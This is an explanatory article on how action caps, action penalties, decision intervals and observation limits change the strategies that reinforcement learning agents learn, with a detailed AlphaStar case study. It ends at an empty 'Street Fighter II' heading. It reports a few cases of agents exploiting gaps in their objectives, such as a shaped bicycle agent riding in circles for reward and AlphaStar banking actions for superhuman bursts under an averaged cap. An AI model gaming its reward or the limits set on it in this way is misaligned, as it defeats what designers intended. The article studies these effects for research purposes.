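# How limits on actions and observations shape what reinforcement learning agents learn

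## What can be limited, and why a limit changes the strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the problem of learning behaviour through repeated interaction with a changing environment. The agent observes something, acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions comes to favour actions that bring more reward. The strategy it learns results from the reward, the environment, and what the agent can see and do.

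Designers often deliberately restrict what an agent can observe and do. They cap the number of actions per second, slow the agent's reactions, hide some of its inputs, or penalize it for every action. Some want a game opponent that plays like a person, and others want a robot that uses less energy. In both cases, the restriction may lead the agent to an entirely different strategy as well as slowing it down.

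### The loop, and where a limit enters it

StarCraft II is a convenient example. In this real-time strategy game, players gather minerals, build armies and fight, and the agent plays one side. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action, such as ordering a group of soldiers to move. The reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or, in a small practice scenario, a point for each soldier built. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A point that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards.

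The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A StarCraft player, however, never sees the full state, because fog covers the parts of the map where the player has no units. This condition is called partial observability, and it means that a good policy needs memory, for example to account for an enemy army that walked into the fog a minute ago.

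A limit can enter this loop at several points. An action-rate cap is a hard limit on how many actions the agent may execute within a time window. The decision interval, or frame skip, is the number of game frames between decisions, during which the agent repeats the same action. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) trained agents on the shooting game Doom with each action lasting four frames. The game runs at 35 frames a second, so the agents made about nine decisions a second. The researchers also restricted the agents' observations by shrinking their view to 80 by 60 pixels. An observation restriction is any removal, cropping or noise applied to the inputs, or any penalty for using them.

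Reaction delay is the time between an observation and the moment the action based on it takes effect. It is separate from the action rate, so an agent with a quarter-second delay can still issue ten orders a second, each based on an observation a quarter of a second old. Some delay is unavoidable in any real machine. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that computing takes time, so the action that follows an observation may reflect only much earlier observations.

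### Limits and prices

A designer can impose most of these restrictions either as a hard limit, which makes some behaviour impossible, or as a deduction from the reward each time the behaviour occurs, which leaves it possible. A deduction for acting is called an action penalty.

Suppose a StarCraft agent has two tactics that the same soldiers cannot carry out at once. Steering soldiers one by one earns 2 points per action, up to ten actions a second. A planned attack earns 8 points a second and needs only one action a second. With no limit on actions, steering soldiers one by one earns more, 20 points a second compared with 8, although the planned attack earns four times as much per action.

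With a cap of k actions a second, fast control scores 2k points. The plan still scores 8 as long as k is at least 1, so it does better than fast control when k is below 4. If each action instead deducts p points, fast control at full speed scores 20 − 10p and the plan scores 8 − p, so the plan does better when p is above 4/3.

| Restriction | Fast control, points per second | Planned attack, points per second | Best choice |
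|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | Fast control |
| Cap of 5 actions a second | 10 | 8 | Fast control at half speed |
| Cap of 3 actions a second | 6 | 8 | Planned attack |
| Price of 1 point per action | 10 | 7 | Fast control at full speed |
| Price of 1.5 points per action | 5 | 6.5 | Planned attack |
| Price of 9 points per action | −70 | −1 | Neither: the agent does nothing |

A cap on actions and a penalty per action can both make the agent switch to the plan, but they are not interchangeable. A cap of five actions a second produces a slower version of fast control. No penalty in this example does that, because as long as an action adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, ten actions are better than five. As the penalty rises, the agent goes straight from ten actions a second to one. If each successive action added less reward, a rising penalty would slow the agent gradually. If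 the penalty is too high, the best policy is to do nothing.

Russell and Subramanian prove two small, similar theorems about an agent that must choose among decision procedures, each with a known quality and running time. If there is a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty c, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. In one of their examples, procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A six-second deadline selects the middle one. A designer can't single out that procedure by adjusting the penalty, because all three deliver 0.1 of quality per second. Any penalty below 0.1 favours the slowest, any penalty above 0.1 favours the quickest, and at exactly 0.1 all three tie.

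The period over which a designer counts actions also matters. The cap of 3 in the table applies to each second. If the agent may instead take 180 actions a minute, which is the same average, and can change tactics freely, it can play fast control at full speed for about 13 seconds and run the planned attack for the other 47. This averages about 10.7 points a second, which is more than the plan earns alone. The agent still acts in superhuman bursts, even though its average rate is modest. This is a practical concern for game agents such as DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II under a cap with a window of several seconds. A constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping a separately measured cost below a set level, raises the same issue whenever the cost is an average.

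### Why reward shaping is different

Like an action penalty, reward shaping changes the reward, but it is a much older technique with a different purpose. Designers add extra rewards during training to guide the agent towards the goal, but still judge it by the original reward. Careless shaping changes the strategy by accident. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a small example in which a bicycle loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle does best by going in circles for ever. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles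 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, for example a higher number closer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained, and a loop loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Over a whole game the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −Φ at the starting state plus a term for the final state, which designers usually remove by setting the potential to zero there. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, from a given start, shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return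 of every policy. This doesn't change how the policies rank or which one is best.

An action penalty does not cancel in this way. Its total depends on how often the agent acts, which differs between policies. In the StarCraft example, the total penalty for fast control is ten times that for the plan. Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward outside the potential form may lead to a policy that is worse by the original measure, unless the designer knows more about the environment. This does not always happen, since a penalty of 1 point left fast control as the best strategy. But a designer who wants a different strategy has to give up the guarantee, because it keeps the original best strategy optimal.

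A hard limit gets there by another route. It leaves the reward alone and removes policies. If Π is the set of all policies, Π_L the smaller set that respects the limit, and V(π) the return of policy π, then

max V(π) over Π_L ≤ max V(π) over Π.

The best policy in a smaller set cannot beat the best in a larger set that contains it. An agent that can decide on every frame could, given enough memory, copy one that decides on every fourth frame, and an agent with the full view could ignore half of it. This comparison assumes that the opponent stays the same. If both sides train under the limit, either may end up with a higher or lower score. In the StarCraft example, a cap of 12 actions a second would leave the best policy available, but a cap of 3 would rule it out, and the best remaining policy follows a different strategy rather than a slower version of the same one.

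### The best policy and the one that training finds

The inequality concerns the best attainable return. Training often falls well short of that return, and a limit can then help by leaving the agent fewer things to try.

If the planned attack earned 25 points a second instead of 8, it would be the best tactic even without a limit. But an agent that learns by trial and error might still settle on fast control, which earns points from the first action, and never learn the whole plan. Under a cap of 3, fast control earns only 6 points a second, so the agent has more reason to keep looking for other tactics. The trained agent could therefore score higher with the cap, even though the cap doesn't raise the highest possible score.

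Experiments by Kanervisto and colleagues give some support to the idea that a smaller search helps. The researchers removed actions from several games and compared learning curves. In one short StarCraft II practice scenario, where the agent has to build as many soldiers as possible, keeping only the necessary actions significantly raised the final score. In another, about gathering resources, the agent learned much faster. Two simpler scenarios, collecting shards and defeating a small enemy army, showed no benefit. They also tried blocking only actions that were unavailable at a given moment and would have done nothing anyway. This was crucial in the soldier-building scenario, and because it removes no useful strategy, the gain almost certainly came from easier search.

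Results from other games were less uniform. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional platform game, every agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly, presumably because random steps forwards and backwards cancel out. In the harder Doom scenarios, agents with more buttons did better. Six Atari games showed no clear overall difference. Kanervisto and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent learns. But they varied which actions the agent had, not how many it could take per second, so whether a cap on the rate also makes search easier would need to be tested separately.

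In reward shaping, too, the policy that training finds can differ from the best one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns but not which policy is best. Bahrpeyma observes that there is much less theory about when a modified problem is easier to solve than about when its solution stays the same. So when a new strategy appears under a limit, an experimenter has to work out whether the limit changed which policy is best or which policy training found.

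### Human-like behaviour and economy

People who limit agents usually want them either to resemble humans, in speed, movement or strategy, or to do the same job with less energy, sensing or computation. A penalty suits the second aim, because electricity and sensor readings are real expenses that a designer can subtract from the reward. For human-likeness, a hard limit is the more natural starting point, because designers can measure how fast people click and cap the agent at that speed. The cap makes the agent's speed human-like but doesn't guarantee a human-like strategy.

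Still, there is reason to hope that the strategy will follow. Russell and Subramanian distinguish a perfectly rational agent, which picks the best of all conceivable behaviours, from a bounded-optimal one, which runs the best program that its hardware can execute in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the perfect move, but it would run out of time and lose the game. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to people. They model human thinking as the best use of limited time and mental capacity, and try to derive its habits and apparent errors from that assumption.

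Their mathematics includes both a limit and a penalty. Over a whole lifetime, the ideal mind is the one with the highest expected utility among all minds that a human brain could implement. For a single decision, the ideal rule of thumb is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the time and attention it uses. This penalty follows from the limit, because time and attention spent on one decision are no longer available for the next. It can explain why someone who wants to win at least $5, and has seven gambles to choose from, takes the second one because all its payoffs exceed $5 and never looks at the other five. If human habits are good solutions to human constraints, then an agent that trains under the same constraints might acquire similar habits because it also has to save time and attention.

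Whether people really are resource-rational is still an open question. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes shift from presenting a method for building models to claiming that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths call the approach a methodological device and write that it is too early to know how well people fit it. Some of the evidence they review suggests a poor fit. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more information before deciding than the optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy would require.

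Capping a game agent's clicks does not reproduce slow processing, a small working memory or a short list of basic mental operations, which are among the constraints Lieder and Griffiths have in mind. A StarCraft agent that acts no faster than a person, but tracks every unit on its screen and forgets nothing, is solving a different problem from the one people face, and the best solution may not look human.

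## Caps on the number of actions

DeepMind built two versions of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, each with a cap on actions meant to keep it to human speed. The first version beat two professionals in December 2018. It acted more slowly than they did on average, but many players complained that it had won through superhuman speed. The second version, which played anonymously on the game's public servers in 2019, had a tighter cap.

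StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. A beginner manages about 30 and a professional more than 200.

### Between the policy and the game

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the cap as a monitoring layer between the policy and the game. At each step the policy chooses a type of action (such as moving or building), the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before the next decision. The layer counts recent actions and enforces the limit. DeepMind's first version discarded any action over the limit.

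An agent that uses up its allowance on trivial orders has none left for important ones and loses more games. Training under the cap therefore favours policies that ration their actions, which AlphaStar can do by waiting longer between them. A cap added after training would only remove orders from a policy that had not learned to play without them.

### The first version: a low average with fast bursts

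The January 2019 version applied four caps at once. DeepMind based them on statistics from human play, after consulting one of the professionals and Blizzard, the game's developer.

| Window | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

Under these rules the agent could act at 600 APM for ten seconds, which can be long enough to win a decisive battle. It could issue 50 actions in the first five seconds and another 50 in the next five, because the 15-second cap allowed 100. It then had to do nothing for five seconds, but it still had 200 of its 300 actions for the remaining 45 seconds of the minute.

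The caps also did not control how actions were spaced within the five seconds. The game advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted on every step could use all 50 actions in a little over two seconds.

The game's own APM counter and DeepMind's caps count actions differently. The counter counts an order with a target, such as an attack, as two actions and a camera movement as none, while the caps counted the agent's own actions. The counter passed 1,000 APM during the matches, which seems to break every cap in the table, but APM figures from different tools are hard to compare.

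DeepMind reported in January 2019 that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, while the professionals Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch averaged 390 and 678. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

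### Where the bursts fell

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recorded games to see what each player was doing at its fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270) and in its highest five-second rate (495 to 615).

But MaNa's action rate peaked early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either of them new orders. AlphaStar's action rate peaked in the battle that probably won it the game, and nearly all of its commands there mattered. They moved units into position, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies and disabled others. Korzekwa also added pointless clicks to his own play against the game's built-in opponent, which raised his average from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as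 before.

To find out how fast people act in battle, he asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, then collected 51 recordings of their tournament games and used 15. For each player he noted the three highest rates of action over five seconds, and a few more from moments of combat. He did much the same for AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. Some combat peaks were higher, but these tended to include orders to train new units, and Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 from fighting alone. One professional won with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, and each of its wins against MaNa included a burst of almost 500 or more.

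Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in this method. He is not an expert player, and he judged by eye whether a moment counted as combat. His software misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the bins are five seconds long, and it left out some kinds of action that he did not check. These errors could plausibly account for the gap between AlphaStar and the fastest human fighting, but probably not the gap between 500 and the usual 200 to 350. Choosing players for their speed should, if anything, have made the gap look smaller. He concluded that the agent's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

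He also thought AlphaStar was saving much of its allowance for critical moments, which is the same loophole as in the previous section's averaging example. When an agent does this, average APM is no longer a good proxy for human speed, as Goodhart's law would suggest. But the recordings don't prove that the caps caused this. Any player has less to do in quiet periods, and the peak of 495 in the second game was below the 600 that the shortest window allowed. Testing whether the caps were responsible would require comparing the agent with one trained without them.

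The bursts seem to have affected which strategies worked. In one game AlphaStar used a mass of Stalkers, a basic type of soldier, to beat an army built around Immortals, which normally defeat Stalkers easily. Stalkers can teleport a short distance, and AlphaStar precisely controlled several groups of them on three fronts at once. MaNa said afterwards that the agent had been so convinced it could win with basic units that it barely made anything else. He attributed its victories to the speed and accuracy of its control.

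### Is fast execution a form of skill?

Some experienced players think the complaint about AlphaStar's speed misunderstands the game. People can press keys at 600 actions per minute, as MaNa did, so these players argue that the main limit is how quickly someone can work out the right order to give. Years of practice let professionals do this in a fraction of a second, faster than amateurs can. Similarly, a strong chess program would beat a person at speed chess, and nobody would blame the time it takes to move the pieces. On this view, AlphaStar's fast control is a more advanced form of the ability that separates professionals from amateurs.

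This argument has some merit, because according to Vinyals and colleagues, earlier StarCraft programs executed tens of thousands of actions a minute and still never beat a professional, so speed alone was not enough. But clicking on one particular soldier in a moving crowd is much harder than pressing one key repeatedly, because a person has to steer a mouse to the target. AlphaStar specifies the unit directly. People might slow down in combat either to aim or to think, and we can't tell which from Korzekwa's figures.

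The choice of cap depends on what the designer wants to compare. A cap based on how fast fingers move lets the agent benefit from thinking faster than a person. To test whether the agent makes better decisions at equal speed, the cap should be closer to the rate at which people give useful orders in battle. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no notion of fairness is universally accepted for real-time matches between people and computers.

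### The second version: 22 actions in five seconds

DeepMind limited the version of AlphaStar in the paper by Vinyals and colleagues to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, equivalent to 264 a minute. DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one action consists of a selection, an ability and a target. Moving the camera also uses an action, so the agent has to choose between looking around and giving orders.

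In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, mentioned further caps over longer periods, without giving numbers. These were meant to keep the average rate reasonable as well.

If both versions define an action the same way, the change mainly affected short bursts. The five-second allowance fell by more than half, from 50 actions to 22. The agent's maximum per minute fell by 12%, from 300 to 264, although the longer windows may have lowered this further.

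Excluding duplicates solves another problem. Both versions began by imitating recordings of human games, and the first picked up the human habit of issuing the same command several times. If every click counts towards the cap, an agent with this habit wastes part of its allowance, and one critic suspected that DeepMind had set the first cap high for this reason. The second cap doesn't count repeated commands, so it can be lower without penalising the habit.

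Even with a five-second window, an agent that acted on every game step could use all 22 actions in one second and then wait for four. Korzekwa reports that DeepMind also limited actions per second, which would prevent this if the limit was low enough. In several recordings he viewed from players who believed they had faced the new version, the agent's APM peaked at 380, and the peak did not occur in combat.

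### Actions and effective actions

Vinyals and colleagues compared the second version with human players in effective actions per minute (EPM), which excludes commands that have no effect, such as selecting units that are already selected. The table gives the average, 99.9th percentile and maximum EPM for each of the game's three playable races.

| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
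|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average action rate is slightly higher than that of human players, but its peaks are much lower. In January, the agent had a lower average than MaNa but acted in faster bursts during fights, so the new cap seems to have limited these bursts, which the old cap failed to do.

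The human peaks exaggerate the difference, though. A rate of 4,166 a minute is about 69 actions a second, which nobody reaches with separate keystrokes. Korzekwa points out that a Zerg player can turn a group of larvae into soldiers by holding down one key, and a modified computer can repeat a key more than 100 times a second. Each repetition counts as effective because it produces a soldier, but it requires no aim. EPM excludes empty commands but doesn't separate difficult orders from easy ones, so it can't show whether AlphaStar was slower than people in battle.

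Deciding which actions count as empty also takes judgement. According to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, tools for the original StarCraft make the strong assumption that there is one universally effective way to handle the game. Two of those tools also ignored the first 150 seconds of play.

The EPM figures aren't on the same scale as the cap either. The game's counter records up to three actions for each one AlphaStar takes, so 264 actions can appear as 792. The Zerg agent's maximum of 823 is slightly above that, so the counter and the cap can't follow exactly the same rules.

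### What happens when the cap changes

In the first of two experiments on the cap, Vinyals and colleagues took an agent that had only imitated human games, applied various caps and let it play against itself. The cap they chose for AlphaStar did not affect the agent's performance. A policy rarely reaches this cap if it acts about as often as people do, so the cap mainly restricts behaviour that reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

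In the second experiment, they trained separate agents under action caps ranging from zero to no limit. To save computation, they used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and a shorter training run of 10 billion steps. They also left out the exploiters, which are opponents trained to find the main agent's weaknesses. Each agent then played 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents to get an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" opponent scores 603.

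| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per 5 seconds | Actions per minute | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 528 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | – | 1,392 |

Very tight caps clearly reduced performance, but the agent with half of AlphaStar's allowance was only four points weaker than the one with all of it, a negligible difference. Even with 26 actions a minute, the agent was far stronger than the elite opponent. Most of the agent's strength in this setup came from choosing good actions.

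Looser caps also lowered the agent's rating, which surprised the researchers. The agent with no cap was rated 148 points below the agent with the standard cap. By the paper's rating formula, the agent with the standard cap would win roughly 60% of games between the two. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on refining micro-tactics, the detailed control of units in battle, than on learning diverse strategies.

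The worse result must come from training, because a looser cap can't lower the best possible result against the same opponents. The researchers' explanation fits the earlier example of an agent that settles on fast control and never learns the planned attack.

Other explanations also fit the results. The agents trained largely against copies of themselves. If those copies were equally fast, an agent without a cap learned to beat very fast opponents, which may have prepared it poorly for test opponents that had trained at normal speed. The faster agents might also have caught up with longer training. Chance is another possibility, because 11,000 games measure one trained agent's strength precisely but not how much a second agent trained under the same cap would differ. The drop appeared both at 200% and with no limit, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

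AlphaStar starts from a policy that imitates people, and during reinforcement learning it receives a penalty when its choices differ from that policy's. If the uncapped agent trained in the same way, this penalty would have drawn it towards human speed even without a limit on actions. An agent trained without human examples might respond quite differently to a cap.

### Evidence that the strategy changed

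The Elo ratings measure how well the agents played, not which strategies they used. Testing the researchers' explanation directly would require comparing the units that agents built and the attacks they planned under each cap.

The most direct evidence on this point comes from TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that play before the limits was "a little bit degenerate", with the agent often favouring a single type of unit and ending the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more diverse strategies very soon after DeepMind restricted its APM. His account matches what MaNa said about the January games, and he had watched the agents closely during development. But it is one team member's impression, and there is no count of strategies before and after the change to support it.

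Comparing the two published versions of AlphaStar can't show whether the cap made its play more varied, because DeepMind changed much more than the cap. The second version had a limited camera view, played all three races on several maps and trained against exploiters, which were agents that punished narrow strategies. These changes could also explain the greater variety. The second version reached Grandmaster level, the top league, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, so an agent can play very well under a cap of 22 actions in five seconds.

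Even with this variety, the agent did not play like a person. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised DeepMind, wrote that it had the speed of the best professionals but strategies and a style "entirely its own". Some of its habits were mistakes. In recordings of public games it was suspected of playing, Korzekwa saw it trap its own units in its base with new buildings and persist with tactics that were clearly failing.

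## The interval between decisions

AlphaStar could act in bursts because its action cap let it choose when to act. An agent with a fixed decision interval can't save decisions for a critical moment, because it decides exactly once every N frames.

Most researchers who use a decision interval, or frame skip, do so to make learning easier and reduce computation. But the interval also affects which strategies an agent finds. In one recent experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter II, agents that decided only once a second won every game against the opponent they had trained on but lost to almost every other opponent.

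### How frame skip works

Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, run at 60 frames a second, so an agent that decides once every four frames makes 15 decisions a second. If it pushes the joystick left, the joystick stays there for four frames while the training program adds up any points. If an enemy appears just after a decision, the agent can't respond until its next decision, even if it has no reaction delay.

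Many algorithms learn by estimating action values. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If each action lasts one frame, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward on that frame plus γ times the value of the next decision. If the agent holds an action for j frames, the target becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(j−1) r_(j−1) + γ^j Q(s_j, a_j),

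where r₀ is the reward on the first frame and s_j is the state in which the agent decides again. With γ = 0.99, four frames that earn 1 point each and a next decision worth 50 points, the target is 3.94 + 0.961 × 50, or about 52.

Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) show in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that repeating each action k times in the original game is equivalent to playing a slower game in which every step lasts k original steps and the discount factor is γ^k.

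Agents often learn more easily when they make decisions less frequently. If a reward arrives 120 frames after the action that earned it, an agent that decides every frame and learns from one-step updates has to pass that information back through 120 decisions. If it decides every four frames, the information passes through only 30 decisions, and fewer actions could have earned the reward.

Holding each action for several frames also improves exploration. An agent that moves left or right at random on each of 400 frames typically ends up about 20 steps from where it started, because most of its moves cancel out. If it holds each random choice for 16 frames, it typically ends up about 80 steps away.

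### When the interval is too short

A shorter interval between decisions can make learning harder, even though it can't lower the best possible return. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) proved that algorithms based on action values lose the information they need as the interval shrinks.

Suppose a driving agent is in a state worth 50 points, and steering right earns 1 point per second more than steering left. An action's value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action once and then follows its usual policy. If the action lasts a tenth of a second, the values of steering right and left differ by 0.1 points. If it lasts a hundredth of a second, they differ by 0.01. A neural network whose estimates are off by up to 0.03 points can rank the two actions correctly in the first case but not reliably in the second.

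More generally, an action that lasts for a time δt can change the reward and the state only by amounts proportional to δt. This gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt),

where V(s) is the value of the state under the policy and O(δt) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to the interval. In the limit, every action in a state has the same value, so the values no longer indicate which action is best. Adjusting the discount factor to the shorter interval doesn't prevent this. The proof does assume that value changes smoothly from state to state, which fails at some boundaries, such as the point where a swinging pendulum has just enough momentum to reach the top.

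Exploration can also fail. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a fixed probability at each decision. When decisions come very quickly, the random actions average out and the agent follows almost the same path every time.

Tallec and colleagues fix the first problem by dividing the difference between the two values by the interval:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt.

In the driving example, steering right is then better by 1 point per second at either interval. Their algorithm learns V and A separately, adjusts its learning rates to the interval and explores with random noise that persists over time. They compared it with a standard algorithm, DDPG, on five simulated control tasks. As the interval shrank, DDPG got worse on two tasks and more erratic on a third. The new algorithm kept performing well on three tasks. It was unclear whether it did so on a fourth, a two-legged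 runner, and results on the fifth were too noisy to interpret.

So at least part of the trouble with short intervals comes from the learning algorithm, not the task. But Tallec and colleagues did not study algorithms such as PPO, which learns from the current policy's recent actions and adjusts the policy directly. Their result may not apply to such algorithms.

### When the interval is too long

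In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) found that the best interval varies widely between games. They tested six games, skipping 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. They evolved their neural networks by selection instead of training them with the update above, but the agents faced the same trade-off.

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best agents skipped 180 frames, so they made one decision every three seconds. In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, agents did best when they skipped 60 frames. Pong and Breakout, in which the player has to place a paddle precisely in the path of a ball, required short skips. Agents that skipped 180 frames in Breakout always scored zero.

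Braylan and colleagues suggest that long skips help agents connect events far apart in time and make them try a wider range of behaviour. They also point out that a long skip rules out strategies that depend on superhuman reflexes, which earlier researchers had seen in several Atari games. This is a sensible use of the limit, but holding one joystick position for three seconds isn't much like human play either.

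Metelli and colleagues formalize the trade-off by splitting an agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. The first is the loss from holding each action for k steps, which even a perfect learner would incur. Their bound on this loss grows with k and is larger when the environment's state changes quickly. The second is the learning algorithm's error, and their bound on it shrinks as k grows, other things being equal. The best interval therefore depends on both the task and the algorithm.

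The table gives average returns for four of their eight tasks. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Task | k = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 169.9 | 176.5 | 239.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Mountain Car | −111.1 | −103.6 | −97.2 | −93.6 | −94.4 | −92.4 | −136.7 |
| Lunar Lander | −165.8 | −12.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −44.1 | −122.8 | −121.2 |
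| Pendulum | −116.7 | −113.1 | −153.8 | −283.1 | −338.9 | −364.3 | −377.2 |

In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance peaks at k = 4 and collapses at k = 8, because the pole falls before the agent can correct it. Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, tolerates an interval eight times as long. The algorithm can learn every value of k from the same recorded data, so these gains come from the longer interval making that data easier to learn from, rather than from better exploration.

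Metelli and colleagues also propose a way to choose k without running new trials. For each candidate, they take the return that the algorithm predicts and subtract a penalty for inconsistency among its value estimates. On Cartpole, this method picked the best interval every time. On two simulated walking robots, its choices earned about 5 points less than the best interval on average, compared with best returns of 73 and 102.

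### Agents that choose how long to hold an action

A fixed interval is a compromise when a task has both quiet and busy moments. Braylan and colleagues suggested letting the agent choose a duration along with each action, and several researchers have since built agents that do this.

*Learning to Repeat* (Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, 2017) introduces FiGAR, a method in which the network has one output for the action and another for how many steps to repeat it, usually from 1 to 30. After each repetition, training makes both choices more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

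FiGAR beat the standard version of the same algorithm in 26 of 33 Atari games. Both made the same number of decisions, so the agent that held its actions longer also saw more of the game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, FiGAR scored 33 points compared with 18 for the standard agent. It learned to hold each action for an average of about 14 steps in Freeway and just over 1 in Road Runner. In Demon Attack, however, it scored about 7,500, while the standard agent scored nearly 27,000.

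To test whether the learned durations mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the trained agents choose a new action at every step. Most did worse. The Pong agent went from winning by about 20 points to losing by 21, the worst possible result. This shows that the agents depended on their durations, but not that the durations were well chosen, since an agent that learned to play at one pace might do badly at any other.

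A FiGAR agent can't stop repeating an action early, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge would be a problem in less predictable environments. It also chooses the action and its duration independently, so a driving agent that should either brake for two frames or go straight for twenty can end up braking for twenty.

*TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) deals with the second weakness by having the agent choose an action first and then a duration for that action. The agent estimates the value of each duration with the j-frame formula above. It also observes every step during the hold, which provides extra training data. A three-step hold contains three one-step moves, two two-step moves and one three-step move, so the agent can learn from six examples.

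| Method | What it learns | Does the duration depend on the state? | Does it depend on the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action persistence | Action values for each fixed interval, from which it picks one interval for the whole task | No | No |
| FiGAR | An action and a duration, chosen independently | Yes | No |
| TempoRL | An action, then a duration for it | Yes | Yes |

The difference is clearest on the pendulum task, where holding an action for too long overshoots the balancing point. Biedenkapp and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned, on a scale where higher is better. An agent that decided at every step scored 0.92. When the longest allowed hold was 20 steps, TempoRL scored 0.88 and FiGAR only 0.24. TempoRL also roughly halved the number of decisions. Biedenkapp and colleagues reimplemented FiGAR themselves because the original code wasn't public, which may explain part of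 the gap.

TempoRL learns to make decisions more or less often depending on the task. In Mountain Car it needed about 50 decisions per attempt, a third as many as the standard agent, while in Lunar Lander it learned to decide at nearly every step. In Ms. Pac-Man it matched the standard agent's final score with about a third fewer decisions.

In Freeway, the standard agent learned to walk forward almost constantly and crossed the road about 25 times per game. TempoRL also learned when to stop for a car, and got close to the maximum of 34 crossings.

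### Street Fighter II

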